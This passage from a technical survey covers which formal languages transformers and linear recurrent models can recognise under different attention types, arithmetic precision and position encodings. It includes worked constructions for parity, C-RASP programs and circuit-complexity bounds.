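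Conversely, these transformers can recognise every star-free language. Formulas with "since" as their only temporal operator define all of these languages when evaluated at the end of the string. The formula "$\varphi$ since $\psi$" is true at a position if $\psi$ was true at some earlier position and $\varphi$ has been true everywhere in between. A head can compute this by attending to the latest earlier position where $\psi$ is true or $\varphi$ is false, and checking whether $\psi$ is true there. For the last value written, the formula is "ignore since write 1", and a single head finds the latest write.

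No single depth is enough for the whole class. For every $k$, Yang and colleagues give a language that needs $k+1$ layers. It consists of the strings over $a$, $b$ and $c$ that contain $k+1$ $a$'s in a row once we delete the $c$'s.

Strict masking, which stops a position from attending to itself, also affects which languages a transformer can recognise. Standard transformers do not use it, so the first two positions of a string that begins with $bb$ receive identical vectors in every layer. With hard attention, such networks recognise only the star-free languages in which doubling a symbol never changes membership, so they cannot recognise $(ab)^*$. A special symbol at the start of the string can help tell the positions apart.

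The rule for breaking ties matters even more. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unique Hard Attention* that if ties always go to the leftmost position, the transformers recognise exactly the R-trivial languages. When all scores are equal, a head reads the previous symbol under the rightmost rule, but the first symbol of the string under the leftmost rule. No other choice of scores lets a head always read the previous symbol under the leftmost rule, because position $i-1$ would have to be the only position before $i$ with the highest score, for every $i$ at once.

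### Soft attention and irreversible changes

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, proved that transformers with soft attention also recognise exactly the R-trivial languages. They assume a fixed number of bits, strict masking, no position encodings, and an output read at an end-of-string symbol.

The smallest DFA for an R-trivial language never returns to a state it has left. A transformer of this kind can therefore check whether a string starts with $b$, but not whether it ends with $b$. Over an alphabet of three or more symbols, it can check whether an $a$ comes anywhere before a $b$, but not whether an $a$ comes immediately before a $b$. It cannot recognise $(ab)^*$ or recall the last value written.

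The limit arises because attention weights add up to 1 and a fixed-precision format has a smallest positive number, so only a bounded number of weights can be non-zero. In 16-bit floating point, the bound is about 17 million positions. Everything a head computes therefore depends on how many earlier positions of each kind there are, counted up to some maximum, and this count never decreases from one position to the next.

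This also makes it hard to build even the simplest test, whether some earlier position has a property $\psi$. The obvious head spreads its weight equally over all earlier positions with $\psi$, but if there are too many, every weight rounds to 0 and the head finds none. Li and Cotterell solve this with a further layer. It looks only for positions that have $\psi$ themselves and at which the original head found an earlier one. There are few enough of these for their weights not to vanish. If either head reports a match, the answer is yes. With room for only one non-zero weight, the two heads work as follows:

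| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has $\psi$ | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Original head finds an earlier $\psi$ | no | yes | yes | no (wrong) | no (wrong) |
| Has $\psi$, and original head finds one | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Later head finds such a position | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Either head | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The theorem also holds for average hard attention, which divides the weight equally among all positions tied for the highest score.

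Jerad and colleagues suggest that transformers make sporadic errors on the flip-flop task because soft attention, like the leftmost rule, cannot locate the latest write. This can only be part of the explanation, because the theorem covers only transformers without position encodings, and an encoding that favours recent positions provides a way to locate the latest write. Li and Cotterell's own trained transformers failed on every language they tested outside the R-trivial class, as the theorem predicts. However, vanishing attention weights cannot have caused these failures, because the tests used lengths only up to 500, where 32-bit weights are still far from vanishing.

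### Attention as a running numerator and denominator

In *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) reach a different result for soft attention by modelling arithmetic as a computer performs it. They assume floating-point numbers with a fixed number of bits, no position encodings, and sums computed from left to right.

For a fixed query $q$, a head's output is a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights. The head can keep both sums as running totals $n$ and $d$, which start at 0. When a new key and value $v$ arrive, and $s$ is the score of the key against $q$, the totals become

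$$n \leftarrow \mathrm{fl}(n + e^{s} v), \qquad d \leftarrow \mathrm{fl}(d + e^{s}),$$

where fl means rounding to the nearest available number. The output is $n/d$.

A later position may use any query, so the head's full state is a table with one pair $(n, d)$ for each possible query. With a fixed number of bits there are finitely many queries and finitely many pairs, so the table has finitely many possible contents. The table contains all the information about the past that later positions can get through this head. Each head is therefore a finite automaton, even though the number of stored keys and values grows with the input. The automaton is enormous, but each entry in the table changes independently of the others, so the proof can treat one query at a time.

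### Why repetition makes the totals settle

Suppose the head reads the same string $w$ over and over.

1. The denominator never falls, because $e^s$ is never negative. It has only finitely many possible values, so it eventually stops changing.
2. Reading a symbol adds a fixed number to each entry of the numerator and rounds the result. This preserves order: if $x \le y$, then $\mathrm{fl}(x + c) \le \mathrm{fl}(y + c)$. Reading all of $w$ therefore applies some order-preserving function $f$.
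3. If $x \le f(x)$, applying $f$ to both sides gives $f(x) \le f(f(x))$, and so on, so the values keep rising or stay the same. If $f(x) \le x$, they keep falling or stay the same. Either way they stop, because there are finitely many.

After enough repetitions of $w$, one more copy has no effect, so the head's transition monoid is aperiodic. Parity would need a 1 to swap two values, which would reverse their order, and addition with rounding cannot do that. The argument would fail for integers that wrap around, because they can count in cycles.

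Extra heads and layers do not help. Once every head in the first layer has settled, each new copy of $w$ produces the same outputs as the last. The second layer then receives a repeating input and settles too, as does every layer above it. As more 1s are added to a string of 1s, the network's answer eventually stops changing, but the correct answer for parity keeps alternating. In algebraic terms, parallel heads form products of aperiodic parts and successive layers form cascades of them, and both are again aperiodic.

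Counting modulo 3 is impossible for the same reason. Tracking swaps of five objects is also impossible, because repeating one swap alternates between two arrangements. For this kind of transformer, the result holds even if TC0 equals NC1, but it gives no useful limit on the input length at which a particular network must fail. In 32-bit arithmetic, a denominator that rises by 1 per symbol stops rising only after about 17 million symbols.

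### How rounding preserves more information

The languages that left-to-right soft attention can recognise are all star-free, but some are not R-trivial. In 16-bit floating point, a denominator that rises by 1 per symbol stops growing at 2,048. The numerator can be much smaller, so adding 1 still increases it. Li and Cotterell's proof requires the weights to add up to 1, and they no longer do once the denominator stops growing.

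This is enough to recognise $(ab)^*$. All positions have equal scores, each $a$ has the value 1, and each $b$ has the value −1. As long as the string alternates correctly, the numerator alternates between 0 and 1, even after the denominator is stuck. An error occurs when an $a$ arrives while the numerator is 1, or a $b$ while it is 0. A head in the next layer records whether any error has occurred, and the network accepts if there was no error and the numerator ends at 0.

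Nowak and colleagues use rounding to build a memory that can be overwritten. In 16-bit arithmetic, suppose the numerator is −1, 0 or 1:

| Added to the numerator | If it was −1 | If it was 0 | If it was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| −4,096 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding 4,096 erases the old value, because the small difference disappears in rounding. Then subtracting 4,096 stores a 0, and adding 1 stores a 1.

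They also define a "sharp" version of soft attention, which ignores any input too small to change the denominator. Every change to the state then raises some denominator. Since denominators never fall, the head cannot return to a state it has left, and transformers of this kind recognise only the R-trivial languages. In the $(ab)^*$ example, the numerator would stop changing at the 2,048th symbol.

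To show that these upper limits are exact, Nowak and colleagues assume "free wiring", meaning that the functions that produce queries, keys and values, and those that connect the layers, can be any functions between the relevant finite sets. In a real transformer these functions have a particular form, such as a matrix multiplication followed by rounding. With free wiring, heads can serve as the parts of a Krohn–Rhodes cascade.

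For ordinary soft attention, the upper limit is better supported than the claim that it is exact. Overwriting the memory takes two or three additions, but a head makes only one per symbol, and the proof does not show how a single symbol could trigger a complete write. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes the result more cautiously, as showing that soft attention can recognise "some aperiodic languages" beyond the R-trivial ones.

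The order of addition matters too. Reversing it would replace the R-trivial languages by their mirror images.

### Sliding windows

Many transformers restrict some heads to a window of recent positions to save computation. If every head attends only to the position just before its own, the network's output depends on a fixed number of symbols at the end of the string. A language is called definite if such a fixed number of final symbols determines whether a string belongs to it. The strings that end with $b$ form a definite language, but the strings that contain a $b$ do not.

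Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, show that adding windowed heads to a transformer with global attention can let it recognise more languages. Global attention alone cannot detect whether an $a$ comes immediately before a $b$, and windowed attention alone cannot detect a symbol far back in the input. A network with both kinds of head can do both, so it can recognise $(ab)^*$ by checking that no symbol immediately follows itself. The resulting class is called locally R-trivial, and Nowak and colleagues obtain the same class by placing windowed heads below sharp ones.

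The class excludes $(a(ab)^*b)^*$, the balanced strings of brackets nested at most two deep, where $a$ opens a bracket and $b$ closes one. The string $ab$ leaves the depth unchanged whether the current depth is 0 or 1, so a window filled with $abab\ldots$ does not determine the depth. The automaton can also move between these two depths any number of times. Recalling the last value written is outside the class for a similar reason, since a long run of "ignore" symbols can fill the window.

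A window of one position is the most powerful. A head with a wider window can detect that a symbol occurred in the last few positions, but not exactly where. Giving the transformer each position's remainder after division by a large enough number removes this disadvantage.

The table collects the results for strict masking and no position encodings:

| Attention | Arithmetic | Languages | Can recognise | Cannot recognise |
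|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, ties to the rightmost | any | star-free | last value written | parity |
| Hard, ties to the leftmost | fixed precision | R-trivial | starts with $b$ | last value written |
| Soft or average hard | fixed precision, weights add up to at most 1 | R-trivial | starts with $b$ | $(ab)^*$ |
| Sharp soft | floating point, left to right | R-trivial (exact with free wiring) | starts with $b$ | $(ab)^*$ |
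| Ordinary soft | floating point, left to right | at most star-free, and more than R-trivial | $(ab)^*$ | parity |
| Window of one position | fixed precision | definite | ends with $b$ | contains a $b$ |
| Window of one, plus global soft | fixed precision, weights add up to at most 1 | locally R-trivial | $(ab)^*$ | brackets nested two deep |

### What position encodings add

Nearly all practical transformers use position encodings. The original design adds sines and cosines of the position to each symbol's vector. If their frequencies are rational numbers, the encoding repeats every $m$ positions, for some $m$, and gives each position's remainder modulo $m$. Yang and colleagues proved that rightmost hard attention with such encodings recognises exactly the regular languages in AC0. These include the set of even-length strings but not parity, because the network can count positions modulo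 $m$ but cannot count 1s that way. The original encodings use irrational frequencies, so the theorem does not exactly cover them.

An encoding that never repeats can let a transformer recognise non-regular languages, even if the encoding has only two possible values. Suppose it marks the middle position of every string of odd length. A hard-attention transformer can then recognise the strings $\#a^m\#b^m\#$, which have equal numbers of a's and b's. It checks that the marked symbol is a $\#$, with only a's between it and the first symbol and only b's between it and the last. The transformer does not need to count, because the encoding already marks the middle. Similarly, an encoding that marks prime numbers would let a network recognise strings of prime length.

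Nowak and colleagues exclude position encodings because, with them, the same symbol can have a different effect at each position, so a string no longer defines a single function on the network's states. Li and Cotterell's first paper treats an encoding as a set of extra facts about positions that logical formulas can use, but does not determine which facts the common encodings provide. In the experiments of their second paper, neither sinusoidal encodings nor rotary ones, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, made up for a lack of local attention.

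Hahn's theorem shows that hard-attention transformers cannot recognise parity, even with arbitrary position encodings. The same is true of soft-attention transformers with a fixed number of bits. An encoding changes each head's input, but every head is still an aperiodic automaton. AC0 circuits can simulate a fixed number of such layers, with the encodings built in as constants, and parity is not in AC0.

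In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) find the same limit for much larger networks. They let the length of the vectors grow at least in proportion to $\log n$, so that the network can tell all $n$ positions apart. They also add a polynomial number of blank symbols to the input as extra working space. With a fixed number of bits per value, these transformers compute exactly what AC0 circuits can, provided that a simple algorithm can construct the network or circuit for each input length. If the number of bits grows with $\log n$, they match TC0 circuits instead, which can compute parity.

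## Transformers whose precision grows with the input

A transformer with a fixed number of bits per value cannot recognise parity, however many layers it has. This limit disappears if the number of bits can grow slowly with the length of the input. Under log precision, a network that reads $n$ symbols stores each value in at most $c \log_2 n$ bits, for some constant $c$. That is enough to store a position or a count, but far too little to store the whole string in one vector. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) argue that log precision is realistic because real networks use 16 or 32 bits per value on inputs thousands of symbols long. For 64,000 symbols, $\log_2 n$ is about 16.

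### Counting by attention

If all of a head's scores are equal, the head computes a plain average of the values. If the value is 1 at each position holding a 1 and 0 elsewhere, the average is $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of 1s. Similarly, if the value is 1 only at a special start symbol, the head outputs $1/n$.

Two counts at the same position have the same divisor, so the network can compare the counts by comparing their fractions, and it rarely needs to undo the division. Different counts give fractions at least $1/n$ apart, and log precision can represent that gap at every length.

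One such head is enough for majority, since the network only has to check whether the fraction exceeds ½. *On the complexity of computing Strahler numbers* (2025) gives majority as the standard complete problem for TC0, meaning every other problem in the class reduces to it. Parity requires more computation, because the network must also determine whether $k$ is odd.

### A transformer for parity

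Chiang and Cholak built a network for parity with two layers and vectors of nine numbers. It accepts strings with an odd number of 1s, and reversing the sign of the output makes it accept strings with an even number instead. A start symbol occupies position 0, and $n$ is the number of positions, including that one. The encoding of position $i$ contains $i/n$ and a number that is 1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.

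1. Heads with equal scores compute $k/n$ and $1/n$ and pass them to every position.
2. The feed-forward network at position $i$ tests whether $i = k$. It computes
$$\frac{1}{n}\big[\max(0, k-i-1) - 2\max(0, k-i) + \max(0, k-i+1)\big],$$
which is $1/n$ if $i = k$ and 0 otherwise.
3. In the next layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even positions. Both average the result of the test, and the network subtracts the even head's output from the odd head's.

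The string's parity has now become the parity of a single position, which the encoding already supplies. For 11010, $n$ is 6 and $k$ is 3:

| Position $i$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Result of the test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight in the odd head | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Weight in the even head | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

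The odd head outputs about 0.049 and the even head about 0.007. The difference is positive, so the network accepts. Position 3 serves only as a marker for the number 3, so it doesn't matter that the symbol there is a 0.

For even $n$, the final difference is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where $c$ (1 in the table) sets how strongly the heads prefer their positions. One factor of $1/n$ comes from the test and the other from the attention weights, which the head spreads over all positions. At $n = 1000$, $s$ is about 0.0000015 in size, and the network gives the correct answer a probability barely above ½. Rounding errors must stay below this margin, which takes a little over $2\log_2 n$ bits. With the 24 significant bits of a 32-bit number, the construction is therefore safe only up to a few thousand symbols. Chiang and Cholak ran it on lengths up to 1,000 and found no errors.

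Layer normalisation can restore the margin. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by $\sqrt{\mathrm{var} + \epsilon}$, where var is their variance and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that reduces the vector to $(s, -s, 0, \ldots, 0)$. Its mean is 0, so if $\epsilon = 0$, normalisation turns the first entry into $\pm\sqrt{d/2}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. This value depends only on the sign of $s$, so a large output weight can raise the network's confidence as high as desired at every input length.

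Practical implementations set $\epsilon$ to a positive number, such as $10^{-5}$, to avoid dividing by zero. Once $s^2$ is much smaller than $\epsilon$, $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator and the output shrinks with $s$. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, normalisation with a positive $\epsilon$ reduced the loss, but the loss still rose towards that of a random guess as strings got longer.

The construction also shows why training has trouble finding such a network. If the weight that produces $k/n$ is too large by 0.1%, a string with a thousand 1s appears to have 1,001, and the answer flips. When Chiang and Cholak varied this one weight, the loss oscillated so rapidly that gradient descent would be unlikely to recover the correct value even if it started nearby.

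### Why fixed-depth transformers are in TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can simulate every log-precision transformer. Their argument rests on four premises:

- The number of layers, $L$, does not depend on $n$.
- Every vector in the network fits into $c \log_2 n$ bits, for some constant $c$.
- Apart from the sums in attention, each operation takes a fixed number of these vectors as input. A score, for example, depends on two.
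- A majority circuit of some constant depth $a$ can add $n$ numbers of this size, with rounding.

A string of $c \log_2 n$ bits has $n^c$ possible values, so a circuit with polynomially many gates can contain a lookup table for any function of those bits. The table has one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each output bit, and its depth is 3 including the NOT gates. This works for exponentials, layer normalisation and arbitrary position encodings.

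To simulate a layer, the circuit looks up all scores in parallel (depth 3), adds them to get the denominator (depth $a$), looks up the weighted values (3), adds those (depth $a$), and looks up the output of the feed-forward network (3). With three more levels for the input vectors, the total depth is

$$3 + (9 + 2a)L,$$

which does not depend on $n$.

Merrill and Sabharwal also show that one algorithm, using memory proportional to $\log n$, can construct the circuit for every length. Without such a condition, the circuits for different lengths could be unrelated, and a family of circuits could even solve problems that no computer can. Merrill and Sabharwal tighten the condition from logarithmic memory to logarithmic time in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022). As a result, first-order logic with the quantifier "for more than half of the positions" can express any such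 transformer.

*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that, in most cases of interest, transformers remain within TC0 even when they use more bits. For averaging hard attention, in which tied positions share the attention equally, the result holds without rounding if the network's weights are fractions and it has no layer normalisation. Averaging $n$ fractions can multiply all their denominators together, so the number of bits can grow by a factor of $n$ in each layer. With a fixed number of layers, the number of bits remains polynomial in $n$, and TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers of that size.

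For soft attention, Chiang allows either a polynomial number of bits or exact real numbers. With exact real numbers he requires a margin, but it may be as small as $2^{-p(n)}$ for a polynomial $p$, which is far smaller than the parity network's margin of roughly $1/n^2$. Chiang acknowledges that nobody could compute with this much precision in practice. The theorem is useful because it rules out rounding as the cause of the TC0 limit.

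By Barrington's theorem, tracking swaps of five objects is NC1-complete. If TC0 differs from NC1, no fixed-depth transformer covered by these theorems can do it at every length. Chiang gives another example, using formulas such as $(0 \wedge \neg 1) \vee (\neg 0 \wedge 1)$. A transformer can check that the brackets match, but deciding whether the formula is true is NC1-complete. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that such limits are asymptotic. The limits don't specify a length at which a particular network must fail, and a large network may do well on all the strings anyone tests. The argument also covers only a single pass through the layers, so it does not apply to a transformer that writes intermediate steps and reads them back.

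### If TC0 equalled NC1

Constant-depth majority circuits could then track the five objects, and the argument above would no longer limit transformers on any regular language. An ordinary transformer might still be unable to track them, because a layer of attention compares about $n^2$ pairs of positions and the circuit could have many more gates than that.

With log precision, the transformers that Svete and colleagues pad with blank symbols have enough working space to match TC0 circuits. If TC0 and NC1 were equal for circuits that a simple algorithm can construct, padded transformers could track swaps of any fixed number of objects. Whether transformers without padding could do the same would remain open.

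Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using transformers to test the conjecture. If a transformer trained on an NC1-complete problem generalised perfectly to harder instances, that would be weak evidence that the problem is in TC0, since the transformer could still fail on inputs longer than those tested.

### Shortcuts for soluble automata

The conjecture limits transformers only on automata that are not soluble. Liu and colleagues proved that constant depth is enough for soluble automata. In their task, a network outputs the automaton's state after each of $T$ symbols, and a solution is a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than $T$. A network could achieve low depth by memorising the answer for every possible string, so they look for shortcuts whose width is at most polynomial in $T$.

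For a soluble automaton with $|Q|$ states, their theorem gives a transformer of depth $O(|Q|^2 \log |Q|)$, regardless of $T$. The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times". The bounds on width are much weaker. The vectors can have $2^{O(|Q|\log|Q|)}$ entries, and the width of the feed-forward networks has one term doubly exponential in $|Q|$ and another proportional to $T$.

These are worst-case bounds, and some automata need far less. One example tracks a walker on a row of cells who moves left or right with each symbol, but stays put if a wall blocks the move. Liu and colleagues found that a transformer of depth 2 can simulate this automaton, however many cells there are.

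The general proof turns the memories and modular counters of a Krohn–Rhodes cascade into layers. For a memory, a head attends to the latest write and copies its value. For a counter, a head with equal attention weights adds up the increments so far, and a feed-forward network takes the remainder. Each layer adds its result to the existing vector, so later parts of the cascade can read the states of earlier ones. In the parity machine with a reset button, for example, one layer computes the counter and the next copies the counter's value from the latest reset.

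Tracking a car on a circular track with three stops, numbered 0, 1 and 2, takes two counters. The symbol M moves the car one stop in the direction it is facing, and T turns it round. The order of the symbols matters, because moving and then turning leaves the car at a different stop than turning and then moving. The car has six states, and the effects of the symbols combine in the same way as the six ways of rearranging three objects.

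Adding up all the moves gives the wrong answer, since some of them go backwards. The cascade therefore tracks the direction before the stop:

1. A counter modulo 2 counts the turns. An even count means that the car faces forwards.
2. A counter modulo 3 adds 1 for each forward move and subtracts 1 for each backward move.

On the string MTMMTM, starting from stop 0 and facing forwards, the layers compute these values:

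| Symbol | Turns so far | Direction | Contribution | Sum of contributions | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | forwards | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| T | 1 | backwards | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M | 1 | backwards | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 1 | backwards | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| T | 2 | forwards | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| M | 2 | forwards | +1 | 0 | 0 |

A transformer fills in each column for all positions at once, without following the car from stop to stop. Attention counts the turns, a feed-forward network computes the direction and the contribution, and the next layer adds up the contributions and takes the remainder modulo 3. No such cascade exists for five objects, because the group $A_5$ does not break down into counters.

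### One network for every length

Liu and colleagues' theorem gives a different network for each $T$ because the network must compute remainders. As a count runs from 0 to $T$, its remainder modulo 2 alternates between 0 and 1. One layer of $w$ ReLU units computes a function with at most $w + 1$ straight pieces, so it needs about $T$ units to follow all the alternations. A set of networks that grow with the input does not recognise a language in the sense that requires one fixed set of parameters.

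In 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* removed this dependence for averaging hard attention with log precision. The proof constructs both kinds of part with fixed weights.

A transformer can implement a memory with one layer. Each write gets an attention score of 1 plus a tie-breaker between 0 and 1 that increases with position, and all other symbols score less than 1, so the latest write always has the highest score. This requires log precision because the tie-breakers must take $n$ different values.

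A counter modulo a prime $p$ takes eight layers. The construction relies on an earlier lemma by Merrill and Sabharwal, which shows how a few layers can compute the remainder of a number that is no larger than the current position. A sum of increments can exceed that limit, since each increment may be as large as $p - 1$. The network therefore counts separately how often each increment has occurred. If $c_r$ is the number of times the increment $r$ has appeared, the counter's state is

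$$\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{p-1} r\,(c_r \bmod p)\Big) \bmod p.$$

No $c_r$ exceeds the current position, so the lemma applies to each. The maximum of the remaining sum depends only on $p$, so a feed-forward network of fixed size can reduce the sum modulo $p$.

A cascade of $k$ parts, of which $r$ are counters, needs $k + 7r$ layers. That makes 9 layers for parity with a reset and 16 for the car on the track. These layer counts are larger than in the length-dependent version, but they hold for strings of every length.

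Together with the TC0 bound, this shows that log-precision transformers with averaging hard attention recognise exactly the soluble regular languages if TC0 differs from NC1. If the two classes are equal, these transformers still recognise all the soluble languages but might recognise others too. Chiang came close to this result in 2024, observing that averaging hard attention could recognise every soluble regular language with "suitable position encodings". The newer construction adds no encodings to the input.

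### C-RASP

Averaging hard attention is an idealisation of the softmax attention that real transformers use. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) introduced C-RASP, a small programming language for describing what soft attention can compute. A program is a list of operations, each producing a truth value or a whole number at every position. Operations can test which symbol is at a position, combine truth values with "and" and "not", add, subtract and compare numbers, and count the positions so far where a condition is true. Only counting uses information from other positions.

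To check whether brackets are balanced, a program counts the opening and closing brackets so far, marks every position where there are more closing than opening ones, and counts the marks. On the string)( it computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More closing than opening? | no | no | yes | no |
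| Marks so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two totals are equal at the end, but there is one mark, so the program rejects the string. This language is not regular, and C-RASP can also recognise strings of $n$ a's, $n$ b's and $n$ c's.

Yang and Chiang translate every C-RASP program into a soft-attention transformer that works on inputs of any length without position encodings. An attention head with equal weights computes each count divided by $i + 1$, and feed-forward networks compute the other operations. The number of layers is at most the depth to which the program nests counts, which is two for the brackets.

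The translation also works in reverse, so C-RASP programs and fixed-precision transformers are equally powerful at each depth, according to *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025). The paper also reports that each additional layer lets the network solve new problems. These results are compatible with Li and Cotterell's theorem that fixed-precision soft attention recognises only the R-trivial languages, because the two papers define fixed precision differently. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* applies it everywhere except in the sums inside attention, which keep full precision. Li and Cotterell also round the attention weights, which therefore vanish on long strings.

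### Why C-RASP misses some star-free languages

C-RASP cannot retrieve the last value written, although a single hard-attention head can. Suppose a long string repeats a block of "write 0", "write 1" and "ignore" symbols. Each comparison in a program is between two totals. Unless the totals grow at the same rate, the gap between them widens with each repetition, and the result of the comparison eventually stops changing. Once the comparisons on simple counts have settled, the counts that depend on them also grow at steady rates, so the same argument applies to each level of nesting in turn. A program has finitely many comparisons, so we can choose the proportions of the symbols so that no comparison is between totals that grow at the same rate.

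The string can now end with either "write 0, write 1, ignore" or "write 1, write 0, ignore". Both endings give the same totals at the last position, so the program gives the same answer, even though the last value written differs. Parity fails in a similar way, because after enough 1s, another 1 changes none of the outcomes.

This argument does not apply to $(ab)^*$, because the numbers of $a$'s and $b$'s differ by at most one at every point in its strings. A program can therefore determine the state from the difference between the two counts. For the same reason, C-RASP can recognise balanced brackets nested to any fixed depth.

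The same reasoning separates $(ab+bbaa)^*$ from $(ab+aabb)^*$, two similar languages in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Let the height be the number of $a$'s minus the number of $b$'s so far. In $(ab+bbaa)^*$, the block $ab$ rises to height 1 and returns to 0, while $bbaa$ falls to −2 and returns to 0. Every fall to −1 must therefore continue to −2, and a program can verify this by checking that falls to −1 and falls to −2 have happened equally often.

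In $(ab+aabb)^*$, both blocks rise to height 1, but only $aabb$ continues to height 2. The strings $aabbaabb$ and $aababbab$ pass each height the same number of times in each direction, but only $aabbaabb$ belongs to the language. After a long enough mixture of both blocks, no C-RASP program can distinguish these two endings.

Yang and colleagues completely characterise the regular languages in C-RASP. These languages include all the R-trivial languages but not all the star-free ones, and an algorithm can decide whether a language is among them in time polynomial in the size of its syntactic monoid. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem is of little help because C-RASP cannot express its basic memory, $U_2$. Yang and colleagues instead build cascades from the integers under addition. They must restrict the information one part receives about another's integer, for example to whether it is positive. Without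 this restriction, two parts could store the whole input as the digits of one number and recognise any language.

### Soft attention with log precision

Nobody has determined exactly which regular languages soft attention can recognise with log precision and a single set of weights. If TC0 differs from NC1, all of these languages are soluble. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* leaves open whether soft attention can recognise every soluble language under these conditions.

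Softmax gives every position some weight. If the vectors have bounded size, as they do after layer normalisation, the difference between two scores has a fixed maximum. If that maximum is 10, the favoured position can have at most about 22,000 times the weight of any other. It then receives half the total weight among 22,000 competitors, but only 2% among a million. The other positions can together outweigh its value unless their values cancel or are zero.

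Chiang and Cholak found this effect in transformers trained on the very simple task of checking whether a string starts with a 1. Networks trained on short strings made errors at length 1,000 because the weight on the first position was diluted. Multiplying all scores by $\log n$ solved the problem. The same change raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4 for a translation system trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones.

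Svete and colleagues prove that log-precision soft attention can reproduce averaging hard attention exactly if the factor that scales the attention scores may depend on the input length. It can then recognise every soluble regular language, but the network changes with the length. They consider it unclear whether soft attention can do this without length-dependent scaling. The parity network does not settle this, because its position encodings $i/n$ also depend on the length.

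The reverse simulation is also uncertain. Yang and Chiang point out that soft attention can divide its weight unevenly among several positions, which averaging hard attention cannot, so a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the other.

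## Linear recurrences and the transition matrices they need

If TC0 differs from NC1, a transformer of fixed depth cannot track swaps of five objects. A linear recurrence can track them with one layer and a state of five numbers, provided its transition matrices have the right form. Many designs restrict these matrices to save computation, and some of the restrictions prevent the recurrence from recognising even a language as simple as parity.

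### One matrix per symbol

One layer with the update $H_t = A(x_t)H_{t-1} + B(x_t)$ can recognise any regular language. Let the state $H_t$ be a one-hot vector with one entry per automaton state, let $B$ be zero, and let $A(\sigma)$ be the second-order network's matrix $T_\sigma$, which maps each automaton state to the state that follows it on reading $\sigma$. Each step then carries out one transition of the automaton and is linear in the previous state.

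The obstacle is the amount of computation. Hardware processes a string in parallel by merging neighbouring steps. Step $(A_1, B_1)$ followed by step $(A_2, B_2)$ has the same effect as the single step $(A_2A_1,\ A_2B_1 + B_2)$. Multiplying two general $n$ by $n$ matrices in the usual way takes $n^3$ multiplications, which is 262,144 for $n = 64$, while diagonal matrices of that size need only 64. Designers also tend to keep the norm of $A$, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, at 1 or below so that the state does not explode on long inputs.

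### Fixed and diagonal matrices

Writing out all the steps gives

$$H_t = A_t \cdots A_1 H_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{t} A_t \cdots A_{j+1} B_j.$$

If the matrix is the same for every symbol, the products are powers of one matrix. If the matrices are diagonal, each entry of a product is a product of ordinary numbers. Constant-depth majority circuits can compute both kinds of product, and the sum. In 2024 Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal used this to show that S4, whose matrix is fixed, and Mamba, whose matrices are diagonal, are in TC0. If TC0 differs from NC1, neither can track the order of five objects as they are rearranged.

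For diagonal matrices, *Yggdrasil* (Santoni, 2026) proves a version that doesn't depend on the conjecture. No stack of diagonal layers can track the group $A_5$ if each layer reaches only finitely many states, even if each layer's matrix can depend on the states of the layers below.

A diagonal layer updates each entry of its state by a map $x \mapsto ax + b$. If several such maps permute the same finite set of real or complex values, they all fix the average of the set, so each is a rotation of the complex plane about that point. Rotations about the same point commute, so each layer contains only commutative groups, and a cascade of such layers contains only soluble ones.

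### Non-negative diagonal matrices

Mamba and the similar gated linear attention (GLA) use diagonal transition matrices with entries between 0 and 1. Yash Sarrof, Yana Veitsman and Michael Hahn proved in 2024 that non-negative diagonal recurrences with finite precision can recognise all star-free languages but not parity.

Recognising a star-free language requires only resettable memories, and each entry of the state can act as such a memory. The entry works like the LSTM cell that stores the last value written, with $a$ as the forget gate and $b$ as the new value. Stacked layers then form a Krohn–Rhodes cascade of these memories.

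For the upper limit, Nowak and colleagues give a short proof in floating-point arithmetic. The computer updates an entry by

$$x \mapsto \mathrm{fl}(\mathrm{fl}(ax) + b).$$

If $a \ge 0$, the update preserves order, so repeating it always ends at a fixed value, as it does for the running totals in soft attention. Every layer is therefore aperiodic, and so is any stack of layers.

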